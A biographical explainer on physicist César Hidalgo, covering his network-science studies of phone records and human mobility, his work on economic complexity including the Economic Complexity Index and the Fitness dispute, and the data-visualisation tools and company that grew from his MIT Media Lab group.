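# César Hidalgo: from physics in Chile to the MIT Media Lab, Toulouse and the study of how people judge AI

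## Who is César Hidalgo, and how did he move from physics to the study of people?

César A. Hidalgo, born in Santiago, Chile, on 22 December 1979, is a physicist who studies how teams, cities and nations learn. Economists know him as a founder of economic complexity, a field that infers a place's know-how from the mix of things it produces. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are more likely to know him for *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments in which he and four co-authors compared people's reactions to the same act by a human or a machine. Both of his degrees are in physics. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that he never got a degree in economics, though by then he had worked on economic topics for about fourteen years.

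His main posts, according to Hidalgo's own CV of about 2021 and a later *CV* on the website of Corvinus University of Budapest:

- 2008–2010: postdoctoral research fellow, Harvard Kennedy School
- 2010–2019: assistant professor, then from 2015 associate professor, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he led a research group at the Media Lab
- 2019–present: director of the Center for Collective Learning in Toulouse, with a chair until 2023 from the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), a French AI research institute
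- 2019–present: honorary professor, University of Manchester
- 2019–2023: visiting professor, Harvard School of Engineering and Applied Sciences
- 2023–2026: head of a research centre at Corvinus University of Budapest
- 2024–present: full professor, Toulouse School of Economics, after three years as an associate member

His books:

- *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (2011; MIT Press edition 2014), with Ricardo Hausmann and others
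- *Why Information Grows* (2015)
- *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), with Diana Orghian, Jordi Albo-Canals, Filipa de Almeida and Natalia Martin
- *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025)

A few of these dates differ between sources. In the Corvinus list, the Harvard fellowship begins in 2007, a year before Hidalgo had his doctorate. In the notes to Origins Podcast's *Episode 25*, the first release of *How Humans Judge Machines* is dated September 2020, before the MIT Press edition.

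### Physics in Santiago

Hidalgo has described his childhood several times, most fully in *César Hidalgo, PhD*, a profile on I Am Scientist, a website that introduces working scientists to school classes. He preferred the library to playing, and he helped the librarian put the card catalogue in order. He wrote down where he found the animals in his backyard and what environment they lived in. He also kept "field notes" on his classmates to try to work out why they acted as they did.

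Where Hidalgo grew up, good students became engineers, lawyers or doctors. In a 2016 audio portrait by the MIT Media Lab, he recalled that becoming an inventor or a scientist "was not an option" in that society. In the late 1990s he watched *Scientific American Frontiers*, a television programme with Alan Alda, on cable. Many episodes took place at the Media Lab, but he didn't know where it was.

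Astronomy drew Hidalgo to physics in his last year of school. He enrolled at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile but gave up on astronomy after a couple of years because, he says in the profile, "I wanted to understand people", and physics did not seem the best way to do that. He found instead the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts and collective behaviour that nobody could work out from one part alone.

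Hidalgo dates his Chilean degree to 2004 on his CV, but he lists himself as a student at the university from 1998 to 2003 in the timeline on his website, under *Bio*. Most likely he finished his studies in 2003 and the university conferred the degree the following year, though he does not say so in either place.

Hidalgo told this story as an MIT professor, and hindsight tends to shape how people describe their childhoods. His early publications do support the last part of the story. In 2005 Hidalgo, the physicist Francisco Claro and the ecologist Pablo Marquet, both of the Universidad Católica, worked out in *Stationary States of a Random Copying Mechanism over a Complex Networks* what happens when people in a network copy one another at random. In their model each person holds one of several "states", such as opinions or fashions, and at each step someone adopts the state of a randomly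 chosen neighbour. If a few people have a great many connections, a state that starts among them spreads much further than one that starts elsewhere. Once the system settles, however, the mix of states is the same among well-connected and poorly connected people.

The paper uses equations and a simulation of 1,000 imaginary people, with no data about real ones, but its subject is already social influence. The work started in Chile. By the time the paper appeared, Hidalgo had a Notre Dame e-mail address, and he thanked a professor named Barabási for discussing the work with him.

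### Network science and Notre Dame

Hidalgo arrived at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, in 2004. He had a fellowship from its Kellogg Institute for International Studies, whose typical graduate student was a social scientist working on Latin America. According to the university's *Kellogg PhD Fellow Alumni Profile*, he credits the extra money with letting him go to Boston to work with his doctoral supervisor, the physicist Albert-László Barabási. He completed his doctorate in 2008.

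Barabási had helped turn network science, the study of systems as nodes joined by links, into a field of its own. The nodes may be people linked by phone calls or proteins linked by chemical interactions. Whatever the nodes are, researchers can measure how many links each one has (its *degree*) and how often two of its neighbours are also linked to each other (*clustering*). In 1999 Barabási and Réka Albert published a much-cited account of why some networks have a few hubs with far more links than the average node.

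Physicists carried this into social life partly because of their training. Statistical physics explains how a gas or a magnet behaves from the combined effect of an enormous number of particles, without following each one, and physicists who work in it are used to random walks and long-tailed distributions. These tools need a lot of data, and until the 2000s hardly anyone had that much data about people. Social scientists relied on surveys, interviews and direct observation. Eagle called this an arduous process in his MIT thesis, *Machine Perception and Learning of Complex Social Systems*, which drew on the phones of 100 volunteers. Meanwhile, telephone companies were logging the calls of millions of customers for billing.

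In *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network*, Hidalgo and Rodriguez-Sickert (2007) argued for using mobile phone logs to study social ties. They wrote that survey respondents have biased views of their own friendships and that surveys measure degree and clustering poorly. Mobile numbers were unlisted, so callers probably knew the people they dialled, and nearly everyone in rich countries had a phone. They acknowledged that calls are only one way people express a tie, but cited earlier work in which phone data had accurately predicted the friendships people reported.

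Hidalgo applied the same approach to other large archives. With Barabási and the physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis, he built networks of diseases from medical records, and in 2007, with Barabási and two economists, he published the "product space", a network of traded goods. Hidalgo (2012) later wrote in *WHAT IS VALUE?* that social scientists studying the large scale had always had to add everything up, but that detailed data now let them see "the big picture without losing the individuality inside it".

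### The thesis

Hidalgo called his dissertation *Three empirical studies on the aggregate dynamics of humanly driven complex systems*. The studies are about who keeps calling whom, where people go, and how countries come to export new products. All three also appeared as journal articles in 2007 and 2008.

The phone-call study shows the method at its simplest. Hidalgo and the sociologist Carlos Rodriguez-Sickert had records of almost two million customers of one company in an industrialised country, in ten slices of fifteen days each between April 2004 and March 2005. They defined the *persistence* of a tie as the share of slices in which the two people spoke:

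$$P_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of slices in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ spoke}}{\text{total number of slices}}$$

Most ties were active either nearly all the time or hardly ever. The best predictor of a lasting tie was whether both people placed calls. Of the ties in which each person had called the other during the first slice, 43 percent were still there a year later, compared with 20 percent of ties picked at random. The article ends with the advice to call your friends back once in a while.

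Hidalgo used the same approach throughout the thesis. He took records kept for another purpose, reduced each person, tie or country to one or two numbers, and looked for a regularity simple enough to state as a rule. Nobody in the studies answered questions about what they thought or why they acted. This is a strength where memory and self-presentation would distort the answers, but it does not reveal motives. Hidalgo and Rodriguez-Sickert stated that they were not trying to determine what makes a tie stable. Seven years later, *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) repeated the finding about persistence and still described the reasons for it as unknown.

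### How people move

The best-known of the studies, *Understanding individual human mobility patterns* (González, Hidalgo and Barabási, 2008), made the cover of *Nature* in June 2008. It tested whether people move in Lévy flights, which are random paths with many short steps and an occasional enormous one. Dirk Brockmann and colleagues, also physicists, had raised the idea two years earlier after analysing sightings of nearly half a million bank notes. Most notes travelled a short way between sightings while a few travelled very far, and since people carry money, they might move like that too. Biologists had reported similar paths in albatrosses and monkeys.

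A bank note changes hands, so its path combines parts of several people's journeys, whereas a phone stays with its owner. González and colleagues therefore followed 100,000 people for six months, chosen at random from more than six million anonymised customers of a European phone company. Each time one of them made or received a call or text message, the company had logged the tower that handled it. This gave 16,264,308 displacements, or about 160 per person. Because people use their phones in bursts, with long gaps in between, the team checked the results on a second set of 206 people whose location the network had recorded every two hours for a week. Each tower served about three square kilometres on average, so the records usually missed trips as short as a walk to the corner shop.

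Taken over everybody, the distances did look much like those of the bank notes. The probability of a displacement of length $\Delta r$ followed what physicists call a truncated power law:

$$P(\Delta r) = (\Delta r + \Delta r_0)^{-\beta}\, e^{-\Delta r/\kappa}$$

Here $\Delta r_0$ is 1.5 kilometres and $\beta$ is about 1.75, close to the 1.59 that Brockmann's group had found for the movement of money. The first factor makes long trips rarer than short ones without ruling them out, and the exponential cuts them off beyond $\kappa$, which was 400 kilometres in the large sample.

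A curve like this can arise in more than one way. Every individual might be wandering in a Lévy flight. Or each might keep to a range of their own, with the long tail appearing only because some people's ranges are far larger than others'. Or both might be true at once. To tell these apart the team computed each person's *radius of gyration*, a measure borrowed from mechanics. It is the typical distance of someone's recorded positions $\mathbf{r}_i$ from their average position $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$:

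$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}}|^2}$$

Someone who lives and works in one district has a radius of a few kilometres, while a long-distance commuter may have a radius of a hundred. The radii varied enormously, and more than they did in a simulated crowd of identical Lévy wanderers. This ruled out the first explanation, because it showed that people differ in range.

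The team next measured how the radius changed over time. In an ordinary random walk, the radius grows with the square root of time, and in a Lévy flight it grows faster. The phone users' radii grew only logarithmically and nearly levelled off. When the researchers divided the length of each person's trips by that person's radius, the curves for people who stayed near home matched those for long-distance travellers. People's trips resembled a Lévy flight within their own range, but lacked the very long jumps beyond it that define one.

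Habit kept people in place. The chance that a person would be back where the researchers first saw them peaked after 24, 48 and 72 hours, while for a random walker it would have declined smoothly. The team also ranked each person's locations by number of visits and found that the frequency fell roughly as one over the rank, so the third most visited place got about a third as many visits as the first. People were in one of their top two places 40 percent of the time and divided the rest among some 5 to 50 others. One user was at one of two towers in 163 of 186 reports. González and colleagues wrote that "dollar bills diffuse, but humans do not", because bank notes keep changing owners while people return to the same few places.

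Later studies support the regularity. *Social Physics* (2018), a review of research on communication records, covers a study of 90,000 people in which 5 to 20 familiar places dominated most users' days, and another in which the number of places a person regularly visits stayed constant over time. The 2008 article's claim that "humans" follow simple patterns is harder to justify, because its data came from customers of one company in one unnamed European country. The large sample also shows where people were when they used their phones, which is not quite the same as where they spent their time.

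The article also caused an outcry, the biggest of Barabási's career according to BarabásiLab's *About the work*, because many readers first learned from it that a phone call leaves a record of where they are. The customers had not been asked for permission. A review board at the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, had decided in June 2007 that the proposal did not involve human subjects, according to Northeastern University's *Human Mobility is Not Random, Finds Physicist*. Hidalgo returned to the issue in 2013 as a co-author of "Unique in the Crowd", an article on how much privacy is possible in this kind of data when each person's movements are so distinctive.

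## What is economic complexity, and what did Hidalgo add to it?

Economic complexity is the attempt to infer a place's know-how from its products. Hidalgo came to it through the third study in his thesis. He wrote that study with Barabási and two economists at Harvard, Bailey Klinger and Ricardo Hausmann. Hausmann had been asking whether what a country exports matters for its growth, and Hidalgo had network methods that could handle hundreds of products at once. After his doctorate, Hidalgo joined Hausmann at the Harvard Kennedy School. They published the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) in 2009 and, with six other authors, *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* in 2011.

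### The product space

Trade economists usually explained a country's exports by its broad endowments, such as land, labour and capital, or by its level of technology. In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007), Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues assumed instead that much of what a country needs to make one product is useful for only a few others. Making cotton shirts takes different skills from making chocolate, not more or fewer skills. An oil pipeline cannot carry fruit, but cold storage built for one kind of fruit can be used for another. If two goods have similar requirements, the same countries should tend to export both, so trade data can show which goods are related even if nobody knows what the requirements are.

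The team first had to decide when a country counts as a real exporter of something. They used revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports. Write $x_{cp}$ for country $c$'s exports of product $p$, $x_c$ for everything the country exports, $x_p$ for world exports of the product and $x$ for all world exports. Then:

$$RCA_{cp} = \frac{x_{cp}}{x_c} \Big/ \frac{x_p}{x}$$

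If coffee makes up 6 percent of a country's exports and 2 percent of world trade, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in coffee is 3. A country counts as a specialist in a product if its RCA is above 1.

The *proximity* of two products $i$ and $j$ is the smaller of two conditional probabilities: that a country that specializes in $j$ also specializes in $i$, and the reverse.

$$\phi_{ij} = \min\{P(RCA_i > 1 \mid RCA_j > 1),\; P(RCA_j > 1 \mid RCA_i > 1)\}$$

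In a world of three countries, suppose A specialises in products p, q and r, B in q and r, and C in r alone. Both specialists in q also specialise in r, but only two of the three specialists in r also specialise in q, so the proximity of q and r is 2/3, the smaller of the two probabilities. The only specialist in p also specialises in r, but only one of the three specialists in r specialises in p, so the proximity of p and r is 1/3. Using the smaller probability prevents a product with a single exporter from appearing close to everything else that country sells.

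Hidalgo and his co-authors calculated this for every pair among 775 products, using trade from 1998 to 2000. Most pairs were only weakly related, with 65 percent of the proximities below 0.2. The team drew the stronger links as a network and called it the product space. Metal products, machinery and chemicals form a dense core. Around it are separate clusters for garments, textiles and electronics, and further out are mining, fishing and tropical agriculture. Rich countries exported products in the core, while sub-Saharan Africa exported a few products at the far edge.

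To test whether countries diversify into nearby products on this map, the team defined the *density* around a product as the share of its neighbourhood, weighted by proximity, in which a country already specialises. In the three-country world, C has a density of 0.57 around q and 0.4 around p, so q is the more likely next step. Density is the basic measure of *relatedness*, or how close a new activity is to those a place already has. The team then took products in which a country had an RCA below 0.5 in 1990 and checked whether it specialised in them by 1995. For 79 percent of products, density had been higher in the countries that went on to specialise than in those that did not. A country whose nearest existing speciality was at a proximity of 0.1 had almost no chance of specialising in a product within five years, compared with about 15 percent at a proximity of 0.8.

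So a country is unlikely to start exporting even a closely related product within five years. Part of the 79 percent may also reflect how many products a country already exports, since a country with many exports has a high density around almost every product and may add more new ones anyway.

Hidalgo and his co-authors simulated countries moving, round after round, to any product within a set proximity. With a minimum proximity of 0.55, both Chile and South Korea reached the core of the network, Korea much faster. With a minimum of 0.65, Chile could not move at all. From these results they argued the article's larger claim, that one reason poor countries fail to catch up is that they start in parts of the network where the next product is too far away. The simulation held the network fixed, so it left out any change in which products go together.

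### The Economic Complexity Index

The product space shows what a country might make next, but doesn't score what it makes now. Hidalgo and Hausmann set out to provide such a score in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They compared a country to a child's bucket of Lego and a product to a model that needs particular pieces. The pieces stand for "capabilities" that a country cannot import, such as skills, infrastructure and regulation. These capabilities can't be observed directly, so the task is to infer them from the products each country makes.

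The data form a matrix $M_{cp}$, with a 1 where country $c$ has an RCA of at least 1 in product $p$ and a 0 elsewhere. Adding up a row gives a country's *diversity*, the number of products in which it specialises. Adding up a column gives a product's *ubiquity*, the number of countries that specialise in it. Each measure is used to correct the other. Malaysia and Pakistan both exported 104 products, but Malaysia's were exported by an average of 18 countries and Pakistan's by 27.5. The countries that exported Malaysia's products were also more diversified. Hidalgo and Hausmann concluded that Malaysia had more capabilities.

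They repeated this correction over and over. Each country took the average score of its products, each product took the average score of its exporters, and the new scores went into the next round. They called this the Method of Reflections. In the three-country world the diversities are 3, 2 and 1, and the ubiquities of p, q and r are 1, 2 and 3. This is what happens to the countries' scores, counting a full round as one trip from countries to products and back:

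| Country | Products | Diversity | After one round | After two rounds | Final ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p, q, r | 3 | 2.5 | 2.375 | 1.22 |
| B | q, r | 2 | 2.25 | 2.3125 | 0 |
| C | r | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | −1.22 |

The scores draw together, and each round leaves a quarter of the previous gap. Carried on for ever, the averaging would give every country the same number. The useful information is in the pattern of the shrinking gaps, and linear algebra can extract it directly. One full round amounts to multiplying the scores by a country-to-country matrix, where $k_c$ is diversity and $k_p$ ubiquity:

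$$\widetilde{M}_{cc'} = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_p \frac{M_{cp}M_{c'p}}{k_p} \qquad\text{here}\qquad \widetilde{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 11/18 & 5/18 & 2/18 \\ 5/12 & 5/12 & 2/12 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

An entry in the matrix is large when two countries share products that few others make. An eigenvector of the matrix is a set of scores that a round of averaging multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The eigenvector for 1 gives every country the same score, so it can't rank them. The ECI is the second eigenvector, the one for 1/4, which here is (2, −1, −4). Subtracting the mean, −1, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.45, gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A real country with an ECI of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average. Products get a matching score, the Product Complexity Index.

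### Complexity and growth

Hidalgo and Hausmann found that income per person rose with complexity, and that countries poorer than expected for their complexity tended to grow faster afterwards. They tested this over the full 1985–2005 period and over periods of ten and five years. Further rounds of averaging improved the predictions, which were also more accurate than those from standard measures of export concentration.

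*The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo, 2022) illustrates the idea with Peru and South Korea. In 1973 Peru had twice Korea's income per person, about four times its capital per worker and similar schooling. Korea's ECI was 0.86 and Peru's −0.8. The contrast is striking, but Hidalgo chose the pair knowing that Korea had since overtaken Peru.

*Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (Albeaik, Kaltenberg and colleagues, including Hidalgo, 2017) estimates the size of the effect across many countries with a regression of growth from 1973 to 2013. The coefficient on the ECI is 0.0462, or 4.6 percentage points of extra growth a year for each standard deviation, before accounting for another term that reduces the effect as a country's starting income rises. If income enters as a natural logarithm, as is usual in growth regressions, the gain is about 1.6 points a year for a country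 starting at $1,000 per person and 0.6 for one starting at $10,000. Even 0.6 points a year would leave a country about 27 percent richer after forty years than it would otherwise be.

*Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) reports a similar result with more recent data, covering growth in 1999–2009 and 2009–2019. The ECI term is again statistically significant alongside initial income. All of these regressions describe past growth. They show that complexity is associated with later growth, but not whether raising a country's score would make it grow.

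### The dispute over Fitness

In 2012 Andrea Tacchella, Luciano Pietronero and colleagues, physicists based mainly in Rome, published a rival measure called Fitness. They objected to scoring a country by the average complexity of its exports. In *Economic Complexity*, Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017) compared a country that exports ten products, with complexities from 1 to 10, to one that exports a single product of complexity 6. Averaging gives the first country a score of 5.5 and the second a score of 6, although the first exports the same product and nine others.

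Averaging also distorts the scores of products. Having oil is a matter of luck, but the high scores of the United States, Britain and Norway, which export it, raise its complexity score. The Rome group calculated that Qatar ranked 31st on the ECI in 2015 and China 42nd.

Fitness replaces the average over a country's products with a sum, and scores each product mainly by its weakest exporters, as Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Intangibles*, explained. With $F_c$ for a country's fitness and $Q_p$ for a product's complexity:

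$$F_c = \sum_p M_{cp}Q_p \qquad\qquad Q_p = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}/F_c}$$

If countries with fitness 10 and 0.1 both export a product, its complexity is about 0.099, just under the weaker country's score, whereas an average would give 5.05. The reasoning is that a country like Germany exports nearly everything, so we learn little about a product from knowing that Germany exports it, but a product that a very poor country can export is probably simple. On this measure, China ranked first in 2015 and Qatar 118th.

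Hidalgo replied in July 2017 with a new index, ECI+. Albeaik, Hidalgo and their co-authors wanted to avoid the sharp cut-off at an RCA of 1, so they started from dollar exports $X_{cp}$ and corrected them for how hard each product is to export. Three countries sold more than 86 percent of the world's large aircraft in 2015, while many countries sold men's trousers, so a dollar of aircraft exports should count for more. They reported that ECI+ predicted growth better than either the ECI or Fitness, and that Fitness was not statistically significant in the forty-year regression.

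The Rome group answered within weeks. Putting the second Fitness equation into the first gives

$$F_c = \sum_p \frac{M_{cp}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c'p}/F_{c'}}$$

and, as Gabrielli, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), in *Why we like the ECI+ algorithm*, pointed out, replacing $M$ with dollar exports turns this into the central formula of ECI+. They also disputed the Fitness scores in the comparison, which placed Greece above Japan, Sweden and China. In their own published ranking Greece was 34th and the other three were 4th, 14th and 2nd. They could come close to the odd results only by stopping the calculation after one round.

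In *729 new measures of economic complexity* (2017), Albeaik, Kaltenberg, Alsaleh and Hidalgo conceded the main point, calling it "our own oversight" not to have noticed the equivalence. They then wrote a general formula with six exponents, of which the ECI and Fitness are special cases, and tried every combination of −1, 0 and 1. About 29 percent of the 729 versions predicted ten-year growth at least 90 percent as well as the best one. They concluded that the search for a better formula, including their own recent attempt, was "futile".

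The addendum did not satisfy Pietronero and colleagues. They noted that it did not explain the disputed Fitness scores, and that in a few weeks its authors had gone from announcing the best algorithm to saying the choice hardly matters. Their objection about the scores was reasonable, because the July paper gives an $R^2$ of 48 percent between Fitness and the ECI, while two other comparisons of trade data that Hidalgo cites in 2022 found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, or an $R^2$ of about 75 percent.

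The 729 versions do show that growth regressions are a poor way to choose between formulas. For 1998–2008, nearly all versions explained between 16 and 18 percent of the variation in growth, and initial income accounted for most of that. The ECI was a significant predictor in only nine of 15 ten-year regressions, though no version did better. The choice of formula still matters for ranking countries, because one formula can put Qatar above China and another can put it 117 places below, even if their growth forecasts are similar. Fitness has problems too, and Morrison, Buldyrev and colleagues (2017) concluded in *On Economic Complexity and the Fitness of Nations* that the field still needed stable and reliable measures. Sciarra, Chiarotti and colleagues (2020) brought the competing methods into a single linear-algebra framework in *Reconciling contrasting views on economic complexity*.

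### What the index measures

Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017) showed in *Interpreting Economic Complexity* that the ECI is mathematically the same as spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a network in two so that the members of each half resemble one another. Countries with similar exports therefore get similar scores. A high ECI shows what type of product a country specialises in, and rich countries happen to specialise in one type and poor countries in another. Hidalgo and Hausmann had been mistaken in presenting their country scores as generalised measures of diversity.

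Mealy and her co-authors stressed that the ECI is orthogonal to diversity, meaning that if you multiply each country's diversity by its unstandardised score and add up the results, you always get zero. In the three-country world, 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−4) = 0. The two can still be correlated, and in this example they are perfectly correlated.

Hidalgo now accepts that the ECI is not a measure of generalised diversity. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) presents a model in which each economy has each capability with some probability and each activity requires it with some probability. The ECI rises with an economy's average level of capabilities, even when more than half of them are assigned at random. The most capable economies drop simple products and so are slightly less diverse than those just below them, which fits the high scores of Singapore, Switzerland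 and Finland. The result depends on how production works. If output were simply a country's strength multiplied by a product's size, every country would export everything in the same proportions, every RCA would equal 1, and there would be no pattern for the ECI to measure. For economies that resemble the model, the ECI now has a clearer meaning than it had in 2009.

Researchers often calculate these scores for regions within a country, and Mealy and her co-authors found that the ECI of British local authorities correlates with local earnings. But the scores for products are less reliable at this level. If complexity reflects the capabilities a product needs, a product should score about the same whether the data come from countries or from Italian provinces. In *Economic complexity at subnational level*, Du and Zaccaria (2026) calculated product scores from regional data for Brazil, China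 and Italy, and found almost no correlation with the scores from world trade. The problem affected Fitness, which Zaccaria had helped to develop, as much as Hidalgo's index.

Both findings can be true. The high-scoring areas in Britain were mostly urban and specialised in finance and professional services, so the index may have tracked earnings just by separating cities from countryside. Du and Zaccaria recommend taking product scores from world trade and applying them to regions, which they found matches regional income better.

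### Should countries follow relatedness?

Even if countries tend to enter products related to those they already make, a government policy of supporting the most related products could keep a poor country from advancing. Angola's most related products are simple, so the policy would keep it making simple products. Singapore would advance under the same policy because its most related products are complex.

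Hidalgo calls this reading of his work naive. He compares relatedness to a medical risk score, which helps predict heart disease but doesn't cause it. Relatedness gives the odds of entering an activity, not a measure of whether the activity is worth entering. His main argument against always taking the most likely step comes from a model that Aamena Alshamsi and colleagues published in 2018. If the product space is a wheel, with one product at the hub and the rest around the rim, a country that always picks the most related product moves along the rim and reaches the hub late. It would diversify faster by trying for the hub early, when it makes only one in five of the hub's neighbours, because the hub is related to every other product and makes each later step easier.

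He proposes that governments split their support between related activities and a few unrelated ones that connect distant parts of the network, with the riskier share largest at middle levels of development. Some evidence supports this approach. A study of European research projects found that funding helped regions most with technologies at an intermediate distance from their existing ones, since they entered the closest ones anyway and failed at the furthest even with money. Work on Hungarian manufacturing found that foreign-owned firms moved further from a region's existing specialities than local firms did. The argument answers the criticism in principle, but governments could not yet apply it with much precision. Hidalgo acknowledges that the right size and timing of the risky share are an open question except in very simple networks.

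Governments and researchers still mostly use the measures to list promising products. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026), for example, applies density and complexity to 103 AI-related products to find which ones each country might enter next.

### The Atlas and the later books

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* combines the two measures for 128 countries, using the ECI to predict growth and the product space to show how know-how spreads between related products. It also introduced a chart that plots each product a country might make by its relatedness and complexity, so that a planner can weigh how easy the product would be to develop against how valuable it would be. The book suggests that it is hard for governments to start a new industry, but it also argues that some industries will struggle without help. Interactive websites accompany it, including the Observatory of Economic Complexity.

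In the 2007 and 2009 papers, capabilities could be anything from ports to property rights. In *Why Information Grows* (2015), Hidalgo focused on knowledge. He starts from physics, where information means order, and treats products as order that people first imagined and then gave physical form. Someone who buys toothpaste benefits from a chemist's knowledge without learning chemistry. Making toothpaste requires that knowledge, and one person can hold only a limited amount, which Hidalgo calls a "personbyte". A product that requires more than one personbyte needs a network of people who each hold part of the knowledge, and one that exceeds a single firm's capacity needs a network of firms. These networks depend on trust and are slow to build. He argues that this makes growth uneven, because a country can import a machine far more easily than a working group of people who know how to make it.

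This would explain the gaps in the product space, but the trade data cannot confirm it. Two goods have high proximity whenever the same countries export both, whether the goods need the same engineers, harbour or climate. The original authors considered this an advantage because they did not have to guess the cause. Evidence for the emphasis on knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and Hidalgo points to studies that separate knowledge from supply chains and other links between industries.

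*The Infinite Alphabet and the Laws of Knowledge* (2025) moves from where knowledge is located to how it grows, spreads and decays, which Hidalgo describes in three laws. The title refers to his claim that knowledge comes in pieces that, like letters, can't replace one another. Knowing how to grow cotton, he argues, doesn't help in making computer chips. Economists since the 1980s had stressed that one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else, which suggests that knowledge should spread easily. Much of the book consists of cases, including a failed attempt to build a city of knowledge in Ecuador and the migrant Samuel Slater, who helped shape American industry. Hidalgo also asks why Italian aircraft manufacturers turned to making scooters after the Second World War. He had first looked for this kind of move between related products in trade data in 2007.

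## What did he build at MIT, and why did he move to Toulouse?

Hidalgo joined the MIT Media Lab in 2010, more than ten years after he had watched programmes about it in Chile. He led a research group there until 2019, first called Macro Connections and later Collective Learning. Its students wrote papers and built websites where anyone could look through large public datasets. Hidalgo founded a company with one of those students, and it now builds such sites for governments. By his account, MIT denied him tenure in 2018. The next year he moved to Toulouse, where much of his work has focused on artificial intelligence and democracy.

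### The group at the Media Lab

*Cesar A. Hidalgo*, an MIT Media Lab profile from his time there, defines collective learning as "the learning taking place in teams, organizations, and economies". What a firm learns this way is spread across many people, so the firm can lose the ability to make a product when some of them leave, even though the textbooks remain.

In this sense a country that starts to export machinery has learned something, so Hidalgo's work on the product space was already about collective learning. He later stretched the term to cover what societies remember and how they make decisions. The term is now so broad that it is hard to think of a result that would count against it, so it works better as a label for his interests than as a theory.

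Most of the group's tools began as student work. Hidalgo says who built each one on the *Projects* page of his website. Alexander Simoes made the Observatory of Economic Complexity for his master's degree, and Phil Salesses did the same with Place Pulse, in which people compared photographs of streets. Kevin Hu worked on DIVE, a program that suggests charts for any dataset a user uploads, during his master's and doctorate.

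### From raw records to readable pages

The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC) starts from customs records. When goods cross a border, officials file them under an international product code, such as 2603 for copper ore. Governments report the totals to the United Nations, whichezzo compiles them into a table with millions of rows, each listing an exporter, an importer, a product code, a year and a value in dollars. Anyone can download the table, but to learn what Chile sells to the world, they would have to find the right rows, translate the codes and add up the values.

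The OEC does this work in advance. It combines the UN data with figures from national customs agencies, replaces codes with names and adds up the rows relevant to a particular question. It shows the result as a chart, often a *treemap*, which is a rectangle divided into tiles. Each tile is a product, its area is the product's share of exports, and related products have the same colour. A visitor to Chile's page can see at once how much of the country's exports is copper. Another click shows who buys the copper, or what Chile exported decades ago. The software draws a chart for each combination of country, product and year, so Hidalgo can count "dozens of millions" of them, covering more than fifty years of trade. The site also publishes the Economic Complexity Index.

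A treemap is easy to read, but it has the same gaps as the customs records behind it. Those records cover goods but not most services, so a country that relies on banking or tourism appears to export less than it does. They also count the full price of a phone even if the exporting country only assembled it from imported parts.

Data USA, which opened in 2016, brings together public data from different US government agencies. One agency counts people and houses, another tracks wages and a third collects figures on colleges, each with its own files and categories. Data USA organizes these figures by the things people look up, such as a city, an occupation or a university. Someone thinking of becoming a nurse can find on one page what nurses earn, where they work and what they studied. Software puts the latest figures into charts and short sentences, so nobody has to write thousands of profiles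 by hand.

The consulting firm Deloitte was a partner in the project. The site is free and won an Information is Beautiful award in 2016 and a Webby Award in 2017. These awards are for design, and there is much less evidence on whether people make better decisions after using the site.

Two other tools apply the same approach to fame and to friendship. Pantheon, which Amy Yu developed with Kevin Hu and Shahar Ronen, came from Hidalgo's work on trade. He wondered whether he could trace countries' cultural products as the OEC traces their goods, according to Complexity Digest's *The Four Forces That Shape Collective Memory* (2026), an extract from a November 2026 *Nautilus* magazine article. Pantheon records the birthplace and occupation of people with biographies in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia, and it now covers over 80,000 people. Hidalgo is still using it to study why Napoleon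 is known worldwide while few people outside South America know Bernardo O'Higgins, who helped lead Chile to independence. He also uses it to study how printing and television changed whom societies remember. The data measure fame among those who write Wikipedia, which may not match fame among everyone else.

Immersion, by Daniel Smilkov and Deepak Jagdish, maps the people in a user's mailbox. It uses only the senders, recipients and times of messages to show which circles people belong to and who connects those circles. It came out in 2013, just after Edward Snowden's leaks had made "metadata" a familiar word. Five years earlier, many readers of the mobility study had been upset to learn how much their phone records revealed. Immersion let people examine their own email metadata.

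### Datawheel

Student software often stops working soon after the student graduates, but the OEC survived because Hidalgo, Simoes and the designer Dave Landry founded a company, Datawheel, in 2013. The MIT group had released the OEC's code for anyone to use, and Datawheel turned it into a professional service. Datawheel's *About Us* page describes Hidalgo as the scientist, Simoes as the developer and Landry as the one who made the software easy for a wide audience to understand. Hidalgo and Simoes are now Datawheel's co-chief executives.

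Datawheel's service to governments is largely what the group had done with trade data. It collects figures from different offices, makes them compatible, builds a public website and keeps it up to date. In an early example, the MIT group and Datawheel worked with a Brazilian research agency on DataViva, which showed what each municipality in Brazil exported and which occupations its people had. For DataChile, the company combined data from more than a dozen government offices, with money from the state development agency.

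Some of the later contracts include advice as well as software. Datawheel designed and maintains DataMexico for Mexico's economy ministry, which it also advises on economic complexity. It runs DataSaudi with Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Economy and Planning, which wants to find industries other than oil. For Argentina's government, it built a private site that shows gaps in schools, housing and health care, which officials used when deciding on public investment. These descriptions come from Datawheel's *Transforming Data into Insights*, a catalogue for possible clients, so they are a better guide to what the company built than to the effect of its work.

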